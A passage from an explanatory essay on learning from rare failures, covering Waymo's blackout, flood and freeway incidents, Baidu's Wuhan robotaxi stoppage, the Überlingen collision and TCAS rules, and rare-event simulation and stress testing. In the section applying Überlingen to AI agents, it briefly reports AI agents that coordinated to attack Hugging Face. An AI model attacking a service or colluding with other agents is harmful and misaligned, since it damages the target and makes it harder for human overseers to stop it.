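4. *The requests piled up.* In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company describes a "concentrated spike" in requests, which led to a backlog and slow answers. Cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes.
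5. *The cars blocked one another.* Six closed off a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site that summarises a *Fast Company* investigation of city records.
6. *Waymo suspended the service.* City dispatchers had called its hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked the company to stop. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves.

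Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a March 2026 hearing. It also reports that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one at the substation.

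Both sets of figures can be right. Dividing 1,600 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate, because a car may have waited ten minutes and then crossed, and not every long stop was at a dark signal. One car could also stop several times, so the city's 1,600 stops may have involved fewer than 1,600 cars.

The blackout supports both sides of the argument. The cars' skill at crossing dark junctions carried over to a much larger outage, where they used it thousands of times. But the cars also relied on a shared pool of human helpers, which ran short only when a great many cars needed help at once. Waymo says that asking for confirmation had worked well in smaller outages. Those outages were useful practice for each car, but they wrongly suggested that the fleet could cope with a larger one.

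### How a small outage hides a long queue

A short calculation shows how this can happen. The numbers are illustrative because Waymo declined at the hearing to say how many remote workers it has per car.

Suppose each car in the affected area reaches a dark signal every two minutes and asks for help at 10% of them. Ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute. In a small outage with 30 cars, there are 1.5 requests a minute, and the workers are mostly idle. With 300 cars, there are 15 requests a minute but the workers can answer only ten, so the backlog grows by five cars a minute at first.

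The backlog eventually levels off because a waiting car reaches no new signals. If *M* cars are still moving, they make 0.5 × 0.1 × *M* requests a minute, which falls to ten when *M* = 200. The other 100 cars are then standing still, each for about ten minutes.

| Cars in the outage | Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Requests a minute at first | Cars standing still once the backlog levels off | Wait for an answer |
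|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1.5 | 1 or 2 | About a minute |
| 300 | 10% | 15 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 5% | 7.5 | Fewer than 10 on most occasions | Little more than a minute |
| 600 | 5% | 15 | 200 | 20 minutes |

The third row models Waymo's fix, which was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross more decisively. Halving the requests almost removes the queue, but if the fleet then doubles and the number of workers doesn't, the queue becomes longer than it was before. Growth on that scale is realistic. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars across all its cities at the time of the blackout, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, and later had more than 4,000, according to GSMinfo.

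The calculation leaves out cars that need no help but are stuck behind one that does. Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking each other in images of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that remote workers may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A worker who answers requests in the order they arrive could clear the fifth car in a line while the first four are still waiting.

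### When stopping is no longer safe

When a robotaxi can't or shouldn't continue its trip, its usual safe default is to stop. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash.

A single car that is unsure whether a junction is clear is usually right to stop. Stopping slightly delays the people behind it, but driving on could kill someone. Other drivers can go around, and a remote worker is free to help. A developer who reviewed a thousand such stops one at a time might approve them all.

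When hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, each stop does more harm. The second car blocks the lane traffic was using to get around the first, and the remote workers and retrieval crews are already busy. Reviewing each stop separately would not reveal this. Counting the cars would not either, because stops with a common cause amount to very few independent trials under the formula for effective sample size.

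Smith has argued for years that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard for how safe the stopped state must be. In his view, if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it has not clearly done what a fully driverless system should. Pulling over to the kerb would be a better default, and Waymo eventually ordered its cars to do this. But hundreds of cars would need hundreds of free places to park, so someone may still need to coordinate them.

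### Floods

Waymo announced its update for power cuts within three days of the blackout, but it is hard to say whether the update worked. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists the company's troubles up to November 2026, including traffic disruption during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, but no second blackout. The update may have kept the cars from causing newsworthy trouble in a later outage, or it may not have faced a large outage yet.

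The flood failures did repeat. In May 2026, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. The company paused service there and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, which for a robotaxi can mean a software update. It later had to pause service in Atlanta because another car had driven into a flooded street. In November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and this time cars stopped in the path of the water and blocked junctions, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. Waymo suspended service there until the weather improved.

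The May update may have made the cars more cautious, so that instead of driving into deep water they made the opposite mistake of failing to cross wet junctions. Waymo has not confirmed this. If so, the update prevented the more dangerous failure but brought back the problem from the blackout, when cars stood in the road because each car's software rated waiting as the safest option. The lesson about dark signals would then have been too narrow to prevent the same problem on wet roads.

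### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in November 2025. At the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering at Waymo, said that collisions at freeway speeds would be more severe and that construction and police activity could look different on freeways, according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

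Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had driven into closed work zones. Its June recall report described more than a dozen such entries, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The cars returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of them entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

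California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and said Waymo's cars had again entered construction zones after the company took corrective action. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company stressed that the recent construction zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

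| Situation | First failure | Repair | Later failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark signals | Cars waited for remote help, December 2025 | Information about outages, fewer requests | None on CBS News' list |
| Flooded streets | A car drove into water, May 2026 | Recall and software update | Same kind in Atlanta; cars blocking junctions in San Francisco |
| Freeway work zones | More than a dozen entries by June 2026 | Pause, recall, return in July | Same kind, November 2026 |
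| Police slowing freeway traffic | A car tried to pass them, November 2026 | Freeway rides suspended | |

The freeway entries don't fit the argument about rare crises well. Road works are common, the engineers had identified the danger beforehand, and by June they had over a dozen failures to study. Even with that data, they didn't fix the problem completely. Anyone who trusts routine correction has to explain this, but the problem was hard rather than rare.

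The repair may still have helped. The DMV cited one closure after the cars returned in July, compared with more than a dozen entries before. Three cars driving into the same closure are better counted as one failed demand. But readers can't tell whether the rate fell, or by how much, without knowing how many work zones the cars passed in each period.

According to GSMinfo, the San Francisco mayor's office now thinks robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones, and the city marks off large events on the cars' maps to keep them out. This view is close to the fourth premise, that routine skill can't be relied on in a crisis, but it is too sweeping, because some robotaxis did cross dark traffic signals by themselves.

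### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, a large part of the Wuhan fleet of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped without a blackout or flood. Wuhan is Apollo Go's largest operation. At about 8:57 pm, police began to receive calls about cars standing in the middle of roads. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who counted at least 100 stopped cars, and some later reports put the number at 200. Bloomberg put the whole Wuhan fleet at about 400. Several other vehicles ran into the stopped cars. Nobody was hurt, but some passengers sat on elevated roads for nearly two hours because they were afraid to step out into traffic.

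Officials have given only a general cause. Wuhan's police said the next morning that the preliminary cause was a "system failure", and the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although some of the cars had returned to outlying districts in August.

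There are two competing unofficial explanations for Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary conclusion that Baidu's engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. The site Jiemian, in Wang (2026), *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes Tongji University professor Zhu Xichan, who thought it more likely that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's central computers. A later article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states the lost connection as fact and says it triggered the cars' minimal-risk stop.

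What developers should learn depends on the cause. If engineers sent the order, the cars worked correctly, and the remedy is to limit who can stop a whole fleet and how. If the connection failed, the safe default caused the harm, much as it did in San Francisco. After the blackout there, Smith pointed out a similar danger, that a power cut that also took down the mobile networks would leave Waymo's cars with no remote help.

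On either account, the cars failed from a common cause and stopped in live lanes. The harm this can cause had been public knowledge for three months, but from another company in another country. Zhu said that the cars should have been able to pull over. In June, Chinese officials completed a draft national standard that requires a car to manage on its own when communication or remote help fails. A requirement like this can extend the lesson to companies that have not yet had the failure, while a software update changes only one company's cars.

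### What one company's fleet can test

Each stoppage involved cars from a single company, and most of those cars share a design. Waymo could read every car's logs, find the queue that caused the delays and send one update to the whole fleet. The firms behind the routing agents in the earlier example could not do any of this for one another's agents. Robotaxi failures are therefore relatively easy to correct, but they are a poor test of what happens when systems from different developers first interact.

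The failures were also mostly recoverable. Waymo's service in San Francisco resumed a day after the blackout, and Baidu's passengers in Wuhan got home late. Philip Koopman, the engineer who objected to mileage calculations, called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in the Cyprus Mail and said that an earthquake would have been a problem. He wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could handle one. In his terms the blackout was a near miss, though it may have been worse for the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The near miss was valuable if Waymo's repairs also cover broken roads and dead phone networks.

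## The Überlingen collision

People can recognise a near miss, investigate it thoroughly and still fail to prevent a similar accident. On 31 January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided because one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions while the other followed those of a collision-avoidance computer. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided in much the same way near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. The collision-avoidance computers on both aircraft had worked as designed and had given the two crews coordinated instructions.

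### How TCAS II works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The United States began requiring it on larger airliners at the end of 1993, after a series of accidents and near misses, and European countries followed from 2000. Both aircraft carried TCAS II version 7, which needs no equipment on the ground. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air accident investigators, describes this version.

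1. *The aircraft interrogate each other.* Each TCAS unit sends out a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
2. *The computer estimates the time left.* Every second, it recalculates how long it will be until the two aircraft are at their closest, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed.
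3. *It warns the pilots.* At cruising height, a voice calls "traffic, traffic" when about 48 seconds remain. The pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
4. *The two computers agree on a way out.* When about 35 seconds remain, they coordinate by data link, so that one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend". This instruction is a resolution advisory.
5. *The pilots carry it out.* They have five seconds to switch off the autopilot and start to climb or descend, at a target rate of 1,500 feet a minute.

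At the first warning, the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots, which left 50 seconds before the collision. At the second warning, they were 7.11 nautical miles apart, which left 36 seconds.

Either aircraft can climb as long as the other descends, and the identical computers can settle which does by comparing heights. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so it received the advisory to descend, and the two aircraft could separate without crossing paths. If both computers still choose the same direction, the one whose transponder has the higher identification number changes its choice, so they can't get stuck as the two Waymo cars did at the narrow passage.

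However, the computers do not fly the aircraft, and in 2002 no automatic link sent their advisories to controllers in Europe. A controller learned of an advisory only if the crew reported it by radio.

### The last minute

The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The Boeing was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet on a dark, clear night, and their paths crossed at right angles in German airspace that controllers in Zurich managed.

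One controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace because his colleague was resting. He also had to guide a delayed Airbus into nearby Friedrichshafen airport, so he was moving between two workstations with different radio frequencies. To keep the Tupolev and the Boeing properly separated, he should have told the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier than he did.

| Seconds before the collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
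|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Begins to tell the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | | |
| 36 | Finishes the instruction | The pilot is already pushing the nose down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | | The captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | | The copilot points out the advisory to climb; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
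| 29 | Repeats the instruction | The instructor acknowledges it, and the descent continues | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | Is dealing with the Airbus and doesn't hear the Boeing's report | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the copilot points this out too | |

The aircraft collided at 21:35:32 universal time, at 34,890 feet. The Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage.

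The copilot who questioned the descent was sitting behind the two pilots at the controls and had no official duties on that flight. The instructor, who was in command, never discussed the conflict with him. The TCAS advisory to climb came just as the controller finished speaking and the aircraft began to descend. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't given his instruction first.

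The controller then told the crew that the Boeing was ahead on their right at 36,000 feet, when it was on their left and already lower. He couldn't have read its true height from his screen, because the radar picture updated only every twelve seconds and didn't clearly show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

### Two plans, each safe without the other

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, reconstructed the encounter in three simulations. It found that both computers had issued their advisories as designed, and that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed them.

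The controller's plan, though late, would probably have prevented the collision too. He had told only the Tupolev to change height. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev's descent would have taken it about 1,100 feet below the Boeing. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan while the Boeing's crew followed the computers' plan.

This was miscoordination in the strict sense, since everyone involved wanted the same outcome. The two machines coordinated correctly with each other, but the controller, a second authority, made his own plan without knowing about the advisories they had coordinated. Only the Tupolev's crew knew of both plans, and they had seconds to choose between them. They also did not know for certain that the Boeing's crew had received the opposite advisory, although the system is designed to issue opposite advisories to the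 two aircraft.

Version 7 of TCAS could reverse both advisories if a crew did the opposite of what it advised. A reversal would have told the Boeing's crew to climb while the Tupolev kept descending. But TCAS could do this only after the aircraft had swapped places vertically and were more than 100 feet apart in altitude. Both were descending at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, so TCAS did not reverse the advisories. The designers had set such conditions to stop advisories from switching back and forth, which would have made pilots distrust them.

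Before the accident, engineers had developed a software change, CP 112, to fix this problem. When Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with this change, TCAS did reverse the advisories, and the aircraft passed safely if the Boeing's crew obeyed.

### What the investigators found

The BFU names two immediate causes. The controller noticed too late that the aircraft were getting too close, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending despite the advisory to climb. It also names three underlying causes. Rules about TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, Zurich's management didn't keep every workstation staffed at night, and for years it had tolerated one controller working alone while the other rested.

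The first of these deeper causes relates most directly to the Tupolev crew's choice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets common rules for flying, had covered TCAS in several documents, and manufacturers and airlines had added documents of their own.

| Document | Guidance in July 2002 |
|---|---|
| ICAO's technical standards | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory |
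| ICAO's procedures for pilots | Pilots keep their own judgement and full authority over how to resolve a conflict |
| The TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with it |
| The Tupolev's operations manual | Watching the sky and obeying the controller matter most, but manoeuvres opposite to an advisory are prohibited |

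A pilot could find support in the Tupolev's manual for following either the controller or TCAS. ICAO's clearest statement was in the technical specifications for equipment, which the BFU thought was a poor place for it. No document the crew was likely to know stated plainly what to do when a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions at the same time.

In that gap, habit probably inclined the Tupolev's crew to obey the controller, since on an ordinary flight a good crew promptly does what the controller asks. The three pilots in the cockpit had more than 28,000 flying hours between them, but neither of the two at the controls had ever had to respond to a real resolution advisory. They had studied TCAS in class and been shown the equipment in a cockpit, but their airline had no simulator fitted with it. The Boeing's captain had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator a week earlier, and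 he switched off the autopilot within two seconds of the advisory.

The contrast supports the premise that routine skill may not carry over to a crisis. However, it is only one encounter, and the crews faced different tasks, because the Boeing's captain had no conflicting instructions to resolve.

Technical work on the computer system had disabled several safeguards in the Zurich control room. Technicians were changing how the computers divided the airspace, and this had disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. It had also cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens more than two minutes before the collision and called Zurich eleven times without getting through. Their rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before addressing aircraft under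 its control, and they did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency.

A separate alarm sounded in Zurich half a minute before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. A system manager who might have helped was also there, but the controller thought the manager's shift had ended and didn't ask him. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, a study for Eurocontrol, Johnson (2004) faults the BFU for saying little about how an organisation should assess the risks of such work before starting it.

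### The near collision over Japan

In the Japanese case, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had left Tokyo for Okinawa and was climbing through about 37,000 feet. A DC-10 of the same airline was cruising towards Tokyo at that height. A trainee controller confused the two and told the 747 to descend.

TCAS then advised the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain kept following the controller, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. It was mid-afternoon, and the DC-10's pilot saw the danger and pulled up, while the 747's crew pushed their aircraft into a steeper dive. Fullbrook (2002) reported in *Flight International* that the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other, though other press accounts gave a larger gap.

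The two aircraft carried 677 people, according to the report by Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission. The sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

| | Japan, January 2001 | Überlingen, July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's instruction | Boeing 747 to descend | Tupolev to descend |
| Advisory to that aircraft | Climb | Climb |
| Its crew followed | The controller | The controller |
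| Advisory to the other aircraft | Descend | Descend |
| Its crew followed | TCAS | TCAS |
| Light | Afternoon | Dark night |
| Deaths | None | 71 |

The last difference may come largely from the one above it. The BFU concluded that neither crew over Germany could have avoided the collision by eye, because the aircraft were closing fast and pilots can't judge another aircraft's height and path in the dark.

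The near miss matched the later accident very closely. Japanese investigators gave the transport minister an interim report in June 2001, less than five months after the near miss. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) lists its three proposals: that the government review how pilots and controllers communicate, consider better training for controllers, and study how pilots react to collision warnings. These proposals were sensible, but none settled whether pilots should obey the controller or TCAS.

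Fullbrook reports that Japan Airlines changed its procedures after the incident to put advisories ahead of controllers' instructions, but that couldn't help a Russian crew over Germany. When the Tupolev took off, the international rules were still as unclear as they had been at the time of the Japanese incident. The Japanese commission completed its final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, and asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots should comply with an advisory.

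Zurich had also had a warning in May 2001, when aircraft under the same controller came too close while he was working without a colleague to check him. His employer gave him a 30-minute debriefing, kept no record of what it covered, and added a scale bar to every radar screen to help controllers judge distances. Controllers continued to work alone at night, and the scale bar was unavailable on the night of the collision. Johnson finds that the Swiss organisations missed chances to learn from two earlier incidents that resembled the events before the collision. He says they had sound written principles for managing safety but too little experience and too few staff to put them into practice.

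### The repairs and their dates

Most of the international repairs came after the deaths.

| Date | Repair |
|---|---|
| Before July 2002 | Engineers develop the CP 112 change to the reversal logic |
| 12 July 2002 | Japanese investigators ask ICAO to make compliance with advisories explicit |
| 1 October 2002 | The BFU asks ICAO to require pilots to follow an advisory whatever the controller says |
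| November 2003 | ICAO amends its rules |
| 2008 | A standard for TCAS II version 7.1 includes improved reversal logic |
| March 2012 | The European Union requires version 7.1 in new airliners |
| December 2015 | The requirement extends to airliners already in service |
| 2018 | A standard appears for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II |

The date of ICAO's amendment comes from FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, a secondary account. In May 2004 the BFU again asked ICAO to make its rules uniform and clear, so the amendment may not have removed every ambiguity. The BFU also recommended simulator training for Russian crews, at least two controllers on duty in Zurich at all times, and a clearer guide from the TCAS manufacturer.

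Advisories take priority because they come in pairs, one for each crew. A pilot who departs from an advisory also undermines the other crew's, and the other crew can't know this in time. Departing from the controller's instruction doesn't cause this problem, as long as everyone expects advisories to come first. The rule therefore doesn't depend on a computer understanding the traffic better than a controller does. It also works if the controller never hears about the advisory, and the Zurich controller never did.

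The BFU also proposed an automatic link that would show advisories on controllers' screens. This could stop a controller from contradicting an advisory already in force. It would not have prevented the first instruction to the Tupolev, which the controller began giving seven seconds before any advisory was issued.

Version 7.1 addresses the case in which a crew disobeys anyway. Its logic checks whether both aircraft are moving in the same direction despite their advisories, and can reverse the advisories even if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other. Some pilots had also followed the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" in the wrong direction, so the new version replaced it with "level off, level off". That mistake had occurred often enough in service for engineers to recognise a pattern, so this change is an ordinary success for learning from use.

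TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote, while ACAS X takes its advisories from tables that a computer calculates beforehand using simulated encounters. The ACAS X version for large airliners gives pilots the same kinds of advisories as TCAS II and can coordinate with aircraft that still carry the older system, so airlines don't all have to switch at once.

### Did aviation learn in time?

Much of this history supports learning by trial and error. Investigators identified the conflict between controller and computer from an event in which nobody died. The airline involved changed its procedures, and engineers had a software fix before the collision. Investigators in Japan and Germany recommended the same rule change, and ICAO adopted it worldwide.

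But the collision happened 17 months after the Japanese near miss, and the rule took 34 months. The software took even longer. The idea behind version 7.1's reversal logic was older than the collision, but not every large airliner in the European Union had to carry that version until more than 13 years after the collision.

The delay matters a lot in the formula for near misses. If a type of disaster happens at random, on average once every five years, the chance of one during a three-month repair is about 5%, compared with 43% during a 34-month repair. Nobody knows the true rate for conflicts between controllers and TCAS, so these figures only illustrate how much the speed of repair can matter.

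Überlingen is therefore weak evidence for the premise that rare crises give no warning before the first severe case. People recognised the warning and understood it well enough to recommend the right change. The collision is much better evidence that corrective data must also lead to a fix before the next incident. The 71 deaths were irreversible harm in the full sense of the third premise.

A rule adopted sooner might not have saved them either. Russia didn't require TCAS on domestic flights, and the Tupolev's instructor had flown with it in foreign airspace only four times in the first half of 2002. If ICAO had adopted a rule in 2001, it would still have had to get into Russian regulations, the airline's manual and the crew's training by July 2002.

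### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

An AI agent can be in the same position as the Tupolev's pilots. Suppose during the flood, the ambulance service's agent and the bus company's agent agree that ambulances will take the north bridge and buses the middle one. A dispatcher at the bus company sees a queue at the middle bridge and tells the company's agent to send the buses north. Her instruction would be reasonable if the agents had no agreement, just as the controller's would have been if TCAS had issued no advisory. The bus agent now has two instructions, each from a source it normally follows.

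The two agents need a rule for what happens when an owner overrides an agreement, and both sides have to know it beforehand. Otherwise one firm's agent may obey its owner while the other firm's agent relies on the agreement. A better protocol between the agents wouldn't solve this problem, because they have already coordinated successfully. Testing them only with each other wouldn't reveal it.

Aviation's specific rule is harder to apply to AI agents. Pilots can give TCAS priority over a controller because it has one narrow task, its few possible advisories all concern vertical movement, and its authority ends once the aircraft are clear of each other. Agents built on language models can agree on almost anything. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also coordinated with one another, and a rule that put their agreement above human instructions would have made the attack harder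 to stop. A safer rule might give the owner's instructions priority but require the agent to warn its partners before it departs from an agreement. Giving that warning takes time, which the pilots over Überlingen didn't have.

Aviation also had unusual advantages in learning from failure. Both aircraft carried flight recorders. Fire destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but investigators recovered much of its data from the Tupolev's, because each unit stores information about the other. The investigators had legal authority and could address their recommendations to a single organisation that sets rules worldwide. The firms behind the routing agents have no common body to tell them which instruction should take priority.

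AI developers have a large advantage over aviation in speed. Aviation took years to put new collision-avoidance software into thousands of certified aircraft, while Railway changed its deletion rules within days of the PocketOS incident. But Railway only had to change its own service. A rule about whose instruction takes priority works only if every firm adopts the same one, and rival firms may take as long to agree on it as ICAO's member states did.

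## Simulating crises that have not happened

Engineers had run ACAS X through tens of millions of simulated encounters between aircraft by the time it became a standard in 2018. The developers of the routing agents could likewise simulate a thousand floods in an afternoon instead of waiting five years for each real one. But rare failures are just as rare in a faithful simulation as in the world, so a thousand simulated floods may produce none. The simulation may also leave out whatever makes a real flood dangerous. Engineers have several good ways to address the first problem, but fewer for the second.

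### Why plain simulation is slow

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, runs a model of the world many times under randomly drawn conditions and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and there are *n* runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is about

1 / √(*np*)

Here *np* is the expected number of failures, so it takes about 100 failures to estimate the rate to within 10%. For a failure that occurs once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs. At one second each, these would take one computer more than three years, and a simulated flood in which a dozen language-model agents exchange messages would take much longer than a second.

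### Importance sampling

Importance sampling produces the 100 failures sooner by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in reality, then correcting for the difference. Let *p*(*x*) be the real probability of a situation *x*, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. A failure in situation *x* counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

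Suppose the developers make bridge closures so common in the simulator that the agents fail in 1% of runs instead of one in a million. If every kind of failure has become 10,000 times as common, the developers can correct for this by counting each one as 1/10,000 of a failure. In 10,000 runs there will be about 100 failures, which count as 0.01 of a failure in total. Dividing that by the number of runs gives a failure rate of one in a million. This estimate is as precise as one from 100 million runs without the added closures.

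The method can go badly wrong if the developers overlook a cause of failure. Suppose half of the real failures come from bridge closures and half from a stale traffic feed, and the developers make only the first half more common. Their 10,000 runs will again contain about 100 failures, but the estimate will usually be one in two million, half the true rate, and it will look precise. About one time in 200, the runs will also include a failure from the stale feed. That failure will count in full, because the developers did nothing to make it more common, and it will raise the estimate to about one in 10,000, 100 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but the developers will probably run the exercise only once.

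*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with a simulated car overtaking two others. To decide which situations to make common in the simulator, researchers use a stand-in for the car, a simple driving model whose weaknesses they can calculate. When Yang and colleagues used a cautious stand-in to test a less cautious car, the simulator seldom produced situations dangerous only to the less cautious one, and the estimate did not settle on the true crash rate. They then combined three stand-ins with different driving styles and adjusted the mix to each car, which gave the right crash rates with 43 to 46 times fewer tests than plain simulation. For one car, the number of tests fell from 157 million to 3.7 million.

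### Splitting

Splitting works for failures that build up in stages. Suppose the queue at a bridge passes six marks on its way to complete gridlock, and a queue that reaches one mark has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the next.

1. The developers start 1,000 runs. About 100 reach the first mark, and the developers drop the rest.
2. They copy each surviving run ten times from the moment it reached the mark, and let random events take each copy in a different direction.
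3. They repeat this at every mark up to the sixth.

Multiplying the six shares gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million. To bring the error down to 10%, they would need about 5,400 runs at each stage, or 32,400 in total. (This assumes that a queue's chance of reaching the next mark doesn't depend on how it reached the last one.)

Someone has to choose the marks beforehand. A delayed Enactor and an overwritten plan would have been good marks for the AWS outage, but engineers who thought of them would already have suspected the flaw.

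### Stress-testing ACAS X

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail, rather than estimating its failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies it to prototypes of ACAS X obtained from the US aviation regulator.

Each two-aircraft test began with a draw from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come near each other. Researchers had built the model from radar data covering the whole US airspace. It supplied the starting positions and speeds, and how pilots turn and climb when they have no advisory. The search then tried to steer the encounter towards a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator is too complicated to control piece by piece, so the search picks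 only the seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its random events.

The search program gets a reward for a near collision and otherwise loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed. At every step, it also adds to its score the logarithm of the probability of what just happened. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so likelier paths score higher. For example, three events that each have a one-in-ten chance score better than one event with a chance of one in 10,000. Without this term, the search could always succeed by having a pilot swerve into the other aircraft at the last second.

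Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. Their program simulated each encounter 2,000 times and kept the worst outcome, so 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate comparison, plain simulation with the same computing time as the search found no near collisions. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the pilot who had been told to climb did so from below the other aircraft.

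They also searched 100 encounters among three aircraft and found 25 near collisions, some of them caused purely by miscoordination. ACAS X coordinates in pairs, with each aircraft telling each of the others which way to go. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they go above and below it. In rare cases, all three received contradictory messages, so all three held course. Testing every pair of aircraft separately would not have revealed this flaw. The search confirmed a problem that the designers already knew about and were working on.

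The regulator also compared ACAS X with TCAS II version 7.1 on ready-made sets of encounters.

| Set of simulated encounters | Near collisions with TCAS II | Near collisions with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 20% |
| 75 million | 4.4 in 10,000 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 411 in 10,000 | 187 in 10,000 | 54% |

ACAS X did better than TCAS II on all three sets, but the rates differ enormously between sets because each contains a different mix of encounters. The evidence that ACAS X is safer than TCAS II is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of its failure rate.

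### Self-driving cars and invented danger

The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars. Researchers drove a real self-driving car around two test tracks, one urban and one highway, among virtual vehicles that it perceived as real traffic. They had trained the virtual drivers by dense reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions, but it learns nothing about crashes from most moments on the road. The dense version removes those moments from the training data and joins the dangerous ones together, which directly addresses the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described. The virtual drivers behave normally most of the time and act recklessly when doing so would test the car most.

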